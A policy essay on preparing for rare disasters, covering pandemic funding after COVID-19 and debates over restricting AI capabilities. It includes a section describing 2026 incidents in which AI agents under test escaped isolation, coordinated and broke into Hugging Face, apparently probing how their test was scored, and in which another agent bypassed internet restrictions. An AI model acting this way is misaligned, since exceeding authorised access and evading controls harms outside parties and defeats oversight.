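Both findings can be right. The surveys explained what prevention was before asking about it, whereas a real voter may never hear that the government has strengthened a flood barrier. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. An earlier study by Bechtel and Mannino, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), similarly found that people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they had never lived through a disaster.

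If ignorance is the problem, politicians could gain by publicising what they have prevented. This would be harder with pandemics than with floods. Residents can see a barrier holding back a river, but if good surveillance stops an outbreak at ten cases, nobody can show them the epidemic that would have followed.

### Preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 was both a catastrophe and a warning about the next pandemic. Governments spent heavily while it lasted. According to CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*, health aid to poorer countries rose from a steady level of about $50 billion a year to about $80 billion in 2021, then fell back to about $50 billion.

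Health aid has since dropped well below the old level. Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports an estimate of $39.1 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $36.2 billion for 2030. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) uses a narrower definition and projects a fall of 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, to levels last seen in 2008.

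Forgetting explains only some of this. Donors were always going to stop paying for the emergency once it ended, and the later cuts were part of a wider reduction in foreign aid. Health aid is also a rough measure of preparedness, since much of it pays to treat diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis.

Research funding has followed a similar pattern, though. Fleming, Mehr and colleagues tracked grants for coronavirus vaccines from 2020 to 2025. Funders first concentrated on the original virus, then turned to vaccines that might work against many coronaviruses, which would be more useful against a new virus. They then cut their support steeply, especially in the United States. IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) finds that research funding has declined for most dangerous pathogens, and that most products in development have stalled in the first phase of human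 trials. The mission's aim is to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the discovery of a pandemic threat.

The United States accounts for a large part of the decline. It supplied 34 percent of the World Health Organization's money for health emergencies in 2024 and 2025, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. After the United States moved to leave, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about 20 percent. But the American government had not forgotten COVID-19. PBS reports that it gave the WHO's "failures during the COVID-19 pandemic" as its reason for leaving, and its own health strategy still includes detecting and containing outbreaks early. Other governments concluded from the same pandemic that they needed more cooperation.

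Some of that cooperation has lasted. REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026) lists several bodies founded since the pandemic, including a WHO centre that gathers information about outbreaks and a Pandemic Fund administered by the World Bank. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the world is better prepared.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, concludes in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the world is no safer from pandemics. The report's most telling evidence is that vaccines for mpox, a disease related to smallpox, took almost two years to reach the poorer countries affected by the outbreak, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. This repeated one of the best-known failures of the COVID-19 response, the slow delivery of vaccines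 to poor countries.

WHO members adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025 but left out the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that rich countries want fast access to samples and genetic data, while poorer countries want enforceable contracts guaranteeing them vaccines in return. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they settle this dispute. In November 2026 they were aiming to settle it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Negotiators on both sides remember COVID-19, but they still disagree about who should pay to apply its lessons.

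Some of the organisations that watch for backsliding are also closing. The monitoring board ends its work in 2026, and the secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission will operate only until March 2027, according to GloPID-R (2026).

Governments may have been right to cut back. REPPARE argues that the WHO and the World Bank exaggerated both the risk of pandemics and the returns on preparing for them. American officials take a very different view. Their report, described in the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026), estimates that the country needs another $66.9 billion by 2031 for vaccines, drugs and other preparations. Those officials work for the agencies that would receive the money. We can't tell who is right from a few years without a pandemic.

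South Korea did better after its MERS outbreak. It wrote its lessons into law and gave permanent staff the job of applying them, so staying prepared did not depend on a new decision every year, as grants and aid budgets do. But South Korea also had less time to forget, because COVID-19 arrived less than five years later.

### AI agents break into Hugging Face

AI companies had a warning of their own in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. The models were running as agents, which can carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but between 11 and 13 July, without anyone telling them to, they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

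Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public the next day. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), by two researchers at the think tank CNAS, says the evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face described it. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, fixed the flaws and reported the attack to law enforcement.

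METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. CNAS had written in July that the models were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, a developer that only hid the answers better would not fix the main problem.

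Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September. There may be other incidents that are not publicly known, because companies face less pressure to disclose those that stay inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee quoted by CNAS said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". The attack on Hugging Face may therefore have been unusual mainly because it became public.

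### What the attack changed

The companies reacted within weeks. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. But on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated a "critical" cyberattack danger under its own safety rules.

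The problem came back on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes the bypass as the trigger for the pause, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) connects the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*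 (Reuters, 2026).

The recurrence shows that OpenAI's first repairs were not enough. OpenAI responded more strongly the second time, pausing more work and giving up a planned release. These decisions are commercially costly while rivals are still selling new models, and they count against the view that AI developers ignore warnings.

Politicians and regulators acted too, but they had begun some of this work before the attack:

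| Response | Date | Connection with the July attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's and New York's AI safety laws | Legislatures first passed them in 2025 | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress | Introduced 25 June 2026 | None, though the attack gave its supporters an example |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Began before OpenAI disclosed its part |
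| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | September 2026 | Direct |
| Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators | September 2026 | Followed it, but also reflected wider worries about the speed of AI progress |
| White House accord with six technology companies | 29 September 2026 | Followed it, with no clear proof that it was the cause |

Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) gives the timing of the trade commission's inquiry. The promise about evaluators began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. He wanted outsiders to work inside AI companies and check their work, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company might see incidents that never affect anyone outside it. But Amodei also asked the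 industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and neither company could commit its competitors to that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

President Trump signed a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead what he called a Super Intelligence Force.

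By early October, the attack had probably contributed to several promises and pauses but to no new law that bound an AI company, although OpenAI itself had called for mandatory national rules in September. It was too early to know what would last. Flood insurance sales are highest in the year after a flood, so sales in that year are a poor guide to how many homeowners will stay insured. The companies can likewise drop the accord and the promises about evaluators when public attention moves on.

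### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI hope that a smaller disaster will first frighten governments into preventing it. For this to happen, the smaller disaster has to come early enough, and be sudden and shocking enough that people notice. It must also surprise them, or they will see no reason to change their minds. They have to recognise that AI was responsible, and respond by restraining AI instead of investing more in it. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready.

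Pessimists point out that most imaginable disasters fail at least one of these conditions. A pandemic created with the help of AI would be shocking, but investigators might never establish AI's role, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. A government fighting such a pandemic would also have little time for AI policy and would probably want better AI to help find a treatment. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but people may get used to such attacks if they gradually become more common.

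By these standards, the attack on Hugging Face was an unusually good warning shot. It came early, and its cause was clear once OpenAI had identified its own agents. It was less shocking than a blackout, because few people outside the industry felt any effect. Some companies slowed down in response, but the president promised not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of AI more intelligent than humans, doubt that warnings will be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they recall that people used to expect the world to pay attention if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in tests, and most people were unconcerned. Each new case is only a little worse than the last, so none seems especially newsworthy. People may also learn little about much stronger AI from a disaster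 caused by a system weak enough for them to stop. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, companies might reply that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main example of a wasted warning. Many scientists thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, and even that possibility seemed a strong reason to ban the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but no worldwide ban followed. Yudkowsky and Soares think the issue may even be harder to deal with now because it has become more political. They also note that by 2025 the United States was inclined to stop funding such work, so governments did not ignore the warning altogether.

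Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with spaceflight. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could find the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers don't understand their systems in that way, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. The 2026 attack supports part of this criticism. OpenAI and METR reconstructed in detail what the agents had done, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares might have expected, but another agent evaded its restrictions in September. However, airlines and nuclear plants have also repeated accidents they had already investigated, so a single recurrence doesn't prove that AI companies can't learn.

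Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive about the need to prepare, since a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. They observe that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before September 2001, and used attacks by a largely unrelated group as their opportunity. The events of 2026 fit this pattern reasonably well, because the incident reporting bill was in Congress before the attack and the idea of outside evaluators was not new.

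Public concern may also grow without any disaster. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some new ability or social effect of AI might be enough to alarm people. There is some evidence for this. Legislators in California and New York passed their AI safety laws a year before the break-ins, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons because of test results. In their own surveys and other data, Gilens and colleagues also found strong support for disaster prevention before, during and after the worst of COVID-19, so people may not need a fresh disaster to favour preparing for one. But the state laws are fairly modest, and nobody knows whether concern alone would lead to anything as costly as OpenAI's September pause.

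CNAS wants the US government to act on the warning it has already received. It asks for more research on making AI systems do what people intend, government oversight of models that companies use internally before release, and mandatory incident reporting. It also wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI. The centre has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

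The attack strongly supports the requests for monitoring internal models and reporting incidents, because one of the models involved was unreleased and the victim seems to have discovered the intrusion before the developer did. It is weaker evidence about how much research would solve the underlying problem or how large the centre's budget should be. But unlike people who wait for a larger warning shot, CNAS doesn't have to assume that the next one will also do little damage.

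### From computers to pathogens

The attack on Hugging Face provides very little evidence about whether a health ministry could contain an engineered pandemic, and none about masks, tests, vaccines or how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. It also involved a different kind of failure. The agents did something nobody had requested, whereas the usual fear about pathogens is that a person will ask an AI system for help and get it. Better control of agents wouldn't stop a system from answering a terrorist's questions.

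The attack gives some evidence of how well AI companies monitor their own systems. Hundreds of agents took part over about three days, and OpenAI identified them about a week after it ended. A similar delay might do less harm in a biological case, because laboratory work takes weeks or months and the police could still intervene. But the victim of this attack noticed the intrusion and announced it. A pathogen has no victims until it is released, so a company that relies on outsiders to report misuse would find out too late.

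Some of the responses could also help against pathogens. An evaluator inside an AI company could check the company's biological safeguards as well as its control of agents, and a national office that receives reports of break-ins could also receive reports of dangerous requests for biological help. After the Morris worm, CERT became a place to report computer flaws of every kind. Whether the new evaluators and offices take on other risks in the same way depends on how broadly officials define their jobs. South Korea learned mostly about testing from MERS, and the United States learned mostly about drugs and vaccines from the anthrax letters, so an office created in response to hacking may concentrate on hacking.

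Spending on computer security could leave fewer resources for biosecurity. American spending on preparedness for floods and storms fell when attention turned to terrorism, and the agencies that could check AI systems for biological dangers have few specialists and small budgets. If the next few years bring more computer break-ins and no engineered pandemic, officials will keep getting new reasons to spend on computer security but will have only the old arguments for biosecurity.

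## Policies for harms that cannot be learned from by experience

Officials must decide how far to act on the existing arguments for biosecurity before an attack provides new ones. Hardly anyone in this debate wants to wait for an engineered pandemic and learn from it, but people disagree about whether governments should focus on keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from attackers or on preparing for when attackers have them.

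### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure helps attackers more. A virus multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years because they can't interrupt their systems or the firm that wrote the software has closed.

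Their remedy is nonproliferation, a form of capability restriction that they borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect data centres, and require chips that check which country they are in and shut down if smuggled abroad. AI companies would protect their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't ask companies to keep out the most capable states because they consider that implausible. Companies would also filter dangerous requests and check the identity of scientists who need sensitive answers. Countries would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

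A government can pursue nonproliferation without knowing which defences would work, but the evidence that it works is fairly weak. Hendrycks and colleagues say export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, but biological attacks might have been rare anyway if few people wanted to carry them out.

Attackers can get around each of these protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that users can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps or pass an identity check with stolen documents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such failures and rely on several layers of protection. If five layers each stopped half of all attackers, and failed independently, about 3 percent would get through. But once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, the filters, identity checks and monitoring fail together, which is why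 they want a firm rule against publication.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that restricting a dangerous capability gets harder over time. Governments can watch the few companies that build the most advanced AI, because reaching that frontier gets more expensive each year. Any fixed capability, however, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox, gets cheaper to reach, so governments would have to watch a growing number of people.

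Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Her alternative is to treat the interval before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. A simple calculation shows what determines its length. If a model with a dangerous capability first costs C to train, an attacker can afford A, and the cost falls by a factor of f every year, then:

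Buffer in years = log(C/A) / log(f)

Suppose the first such model costs $1 billion and an attacker has $1 million. If costs fall tenfold every two years, roughly as Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, the buffer before the attacker can afford to train a similar model is six years. If they fall tenfold every year, it is three years. However, the buffer ends as soon as someone publishes a similar model, because the attacker can then download it instead of training one.

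Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can keep new models private for longer, and she supports limited restriction for this purpose. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, for example by testing how much AI helps novices, so that work on defences starts sooner. She wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial that year found no clear benefit to novices, but a buffer is meant to give people time to prepare for a capability before anyone has proved it.

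For computer security, Toner would use the time to train infrastructure companies, build defensive tools with the best available models and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biosecurity, she suggests screening orders for dangerous materials, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease surveillance. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

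The plan fails if the defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts, and Toner admits this could happen. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She still thinks governments would do better to use whatever time they get than to try to stop the spread altogether.

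Toner exaggerates her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues. She says they want to prevent proliferation indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Both sides want to delay proliferation and build defences, but they disagree about how much surveillance of chips and computing is acceptable to get the delay. Toner expects the loss of freedom to grow as the benefit shrinks.

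Toner deliberately leaves the danger of AI systems escaping human control out of her argument. She says people have long experience of new tools falling into bad hands, but none of machines more capable than they are. A developer's own system could also cause harm before anyone else has access to it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so that danger arrived before the buffer had started. Hendrycks and colleagues think learning by experience would be especially hard if AI systems began to conduct AI research without people, because nobody could test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. For this danger, they rely on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

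### Giving defenders a head start

Cyber defenders got a buffer of this kind in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, while withholding it from the public. This let them look for flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally good tool.

How much this helps depends on how quickly a flaw is patched once they find it. A browser such as Chrome updates itself often, so a few months may be plenty. Most organisations are slower. If they patched half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, in line with Verizon's figures, about a tenth would still be unpatched after six months. In practice the last systems take much longer, and some in power stations and waterworks may never get the patch.

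Early access may make these slow organisations less safe for a while, because each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If defenders find thousands of flaws at once, a hospital that takes two months to install each patch will be exposed to many more known flaws than before. Policies therefore need to help hospitals install patches as well as help software companies write them.

Some people go further and argue that defenders will always be safe if they have a newer model than the attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, but only as one part of using the buffer.

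### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more sceptical of restriction than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They want governments to build resilience, by which they mean acting before a shock to limit the damage it can do. Most of their proposals, such as early warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful however AI develops.

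They think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If a few companies supplied every AI model, one flaw could affect everyone who used them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on restriction would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model or found a cheap way to train one.

In a 2026 essay, their second for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They count an intervention as more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, if it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule out such measures but demand stronger reasons for them. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict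 encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking, so a successful restriction would have weakened one of the main protections against fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience also comes from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs, have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them so widely that they became a standard way to make software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that society may be able to absorb better AI tools in the same way.

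This example is much less reassuring about pandemics. Defenders learned to protect networks by suffering many attacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that for a brief period teenagers could bring down major websites. A society can survive a few bad years of computer worms and come out with better software, but learning from engineered pandemics in the same way would mean suffering the catastrophe that everyone wants to prevent.

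Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to try to get past these controls. The 2025 test of DNA screening shows that such attempts can reveal a weakness in time to fix it before any attack. But compulsory screening restricts companies that have done nothing wrong, in response to harm that hasn't happened, so it is somewhat extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's own criteria. Their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is more about whether to restrict the AI or the physical materials than about whether to restrict anything.

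Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and local bodies to work together for years, which the United States does badly, while a president can restrict AI companies with one order. They conclude that the country should get better at ordinary policymaking. That would be desirable, but it may not happen within the buffer, which they estimate at a few months.

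### Objections from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. The forecasters expect much faster progress. They think AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and soon become far more capable than people. If they are right, there will be much less time to build resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

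The two sides also disagree about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts that still use old statistical methods, while the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Slow adoption would make misuse harder to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their later essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Defenders usually do, so if institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say, attackers will be using AI before defenders are.

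Another dispute concerns what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, which further research might show to be zero. They put a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goals in this category, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the chance of nuclear war aren't solid either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter at 40 percent or more. The AI Futures Project also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the danger of COVID-19 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread worldwide. This argument is a good reason not to ignore a danger just because it is hard to measure, but it matters less for engineered pandemics, since Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that the risk of biological weapons is real.

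The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. It points out that a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than thousands of cryptocurrencies. Having few suppliers does make it easier for a government to act in an emergency, but Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about shared flaws remains, because one failure is then more likely to affect everyone.

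The AI Futures Project regards Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Both sides favour transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But the project wants to prepare for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk, and resilience helps only if people can still recover afterwards.

### A selfish reason to prepare

Politicians who get little credit for preventing disasters may need another motive to prevent them. Jackson (2026) suggests national advantage in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Using Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in complicated systems, Jackson argues that AI accidents will become normal. The country that gains most from AI may therefore be the one that loses least to accidents, even if another country develops the technology first.

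Suppose, for example, that AI brings the leading country benefits of $100 billion a year and accidents costing $90 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. A rival starts two years later but is better prepared, so its accidents cost 5 percent less and it gains $14.5 billion a year. Its total gains overtake the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started. But if accidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, a rival with the same 5 percent advantage would take about 360 years to catch up. Jackson's argument is therefore strong only if accidents cancel out a large part of the benefits, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

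He recommends fairly ordinary measures. Companies should limit what AI agents can do and how fast, and infrastructure operators should keep a way to run their systems without AI. Many of these measures work even if no one has established who or what caused an accident, which is useful when the origin of an outbreak may remain disputed for years.

Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so most of his argument concerns accidents frequent enough for people to learn from. But he adds that resilience would be critical early in an AI-assisted pandemic, before vaccines or other responses were available, and that better biosecurity would help against natural diseases even if no attack ever came.

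### Charging companies for disasters they could have caused

Governments can also try to bring some of the cost of a catastrophe forward. British banks improved their defences when they had to refund fraud victims. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar incentive for AI developers, who would be presumed partly responsible if someone used their systems to cause serious harm. However, a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

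Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. The company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected damage.

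The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes to close this gap with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award them in smaller cases that could have been far worse. Suppose the same fault also causes an accident with $5 million of damage about once every ten years. An extra award of $990 million each time would cost the company an average of $99 million a year. That plus the $1 million it already expected to lose would equal the expected damage, so the safeguard would be worth buying.

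Such awards might be hard to get in the United States. In this example the award is 198 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. Courts can consider how much more harm the person who sued could have suffered, but most victims of a pandemic would be other people.

Judges would also have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster, which is as difficult as scoring a near miss. If two experts' estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, one would recommend an award of about $1 billion and the other $1 million. A company might prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of the large one, as BP reduced staff injuries at Texas City while its industrial processes stayed dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that uncertainty about who caused the harm makes liability less effective, and that the threat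 of lawsuits discourages useful technology.

Weil's idea seems best suited to accidents by AI agents, where investigators can often trace the fault and a small accident may resemble a large one. Hugging Face, for instance, could show who had broken in and what it had to repair. The idea would help much less with engineered pandemics, because there may be no smaller case to bring to court before the catastrophe. A publisher of free AI models might also have few assets or be outside the court's jurisdiction.

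### Defences that ordinary events test

A health ministry can get feedback much sooner if it chooses defences that are useful every year. For example, filters and better ventilation in schools should reduce the spread of influenza and other airborne diseases as well as an airborne pandemic, so the ministry can find out whether they work without waiting for an attack.

Suppose the ministry installs filters in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100, with 500 pupils each. In a winter when a tenth of pupils would normally catch influenza, the 50 schools without filters would have about 2,500 cases. If filters prevented a fifth of cases, the schools with them would have about 2,000. If cases were independent, chance would typically change the difference by only about 65. Influenza spreads within schools, so the real uncertainty would be larger, and the ministry might need more schools or several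 winters. But it could get a useful answer within a few years, whereas judging a defence by counting engineered pandemics would take centuries.

Surveillance can improve in the same way. Laboratories around the world track influenza every year, partly to choose the strains for the next vaccine. If a monitoring system detects the winter wave two weeks after hospitals start to fill, its operators know it is too slow. The BioWatch air sensors had no such regular test, because the attacks they were built to detect didn't come.

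A defence in regular use is also less likely to be forgotten. If a school turned off its filters, more children might be ill the next winter, and parents would have reason to complain. And if filters prevent enough ordinary illness to pay for themselves, the ministry can install them without first deciding whether the risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 percent a year or one in 10,000. This partly answers Wildavsky's complaint that governments can't afford to prepare for every imaginable disaster.

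Ordinary disease can't fully test defences against a biological attack. Filters do little against an infection that spreads by touch or through food, and an attacker might choose a pathogen that routine tests miss. A measure that works well against influenza may fail to stop a more contagious disease. The ministry would still need adversarial tests and exercises for the parts of an attack that don't occur in an ordinary winter, such as the release of a pathogen in many cities on the same day.

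### A scam, a power grid and a pandemic

The best policy depends a good deal on what evidence will arrive before serious harm does:

| Harm | Evidence likely to come first | What may remain unknown | Policy this favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam | Thousands of similar cases, with measured losses | How often AI was involved | Let defences adapt, and make firms that can prevent losses pay for them |
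| Attack on a power grid | Intrusions, small blackouts, storms and security tests | Whether a capable state is waiting to attack | Delay the spread of the most dangerous tools, give defenders early access and keep manual controls |
| Engineered pandemic | Tests of safeguards, natural outbreaks and perhaps a failed attack | How many people would try, and whether the first success would come without warning | Restrict a few capabilities before there is proof, and build defences that ordinary disease tests |

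Suppose criminals use voice-cloning software in a new scam that takes £1,000 from each victim. If half of the victims report it and a bank needs 100 reports to design a check, about 200 people will have lost a total of £200,000 before the bank responds. This is miserable for them, but refunds can cover their losses, and the bank can measure whether its check works. There is little reason to restrict voice-cloning software for everyone when a delay on suspicious payments might prevent more of the losses.

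Suppose one in 20 intrusions into a power grid reaches the controls, one in ten of those causes a blackout, and one in ten blackouts destroys equipment that takes years to replace. On average there would be 2,000 intrusions for every destructive attack, including 100 that reached the controls and ten that caused blackouts. Electricity companies could learn a lot from these. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. This is good evidence for Jackson's advice to keep manual controls. Storms also give repair crews regular practice, although Jackson warns that recovering from an AI failure may mean finding and shutting down software instead of clearing trees from power lines.

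These averages could be badly misleading if a hostile state had already broken into many companies and was waiting for a war. AI could also make intrusions more successful before companies patch their systems. Temporarily restricting the best hacking tools is therefore reasonable, as long as somebody uses the time to fix security flaws in the power grid.

For an engineered pandemic, the useful evidence is more indirect. DNA suppliers can test their screening, researchers can measure what novices manage to do with AI, and governments can test filters and surveillance each winter. Governments can't learn from any of this how many people would attack if they could. They might learn more from a failed attack, but the first attack anyone notices could be the first to succeed.

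This favours restricting a few capabilities early, for example by limiting the publication of models that match an expert virologist. An unnecessary restriction would lose some scientists time and might make patients wait longer for treatments, but nobody can recall a published model if publishing it proves to be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers tend to grow, so a legislature could make the restriction expire after two years unless new trials justified renewing it. At each renewal, the legislature would have to ask whether the ministry had used the time to build any defences.
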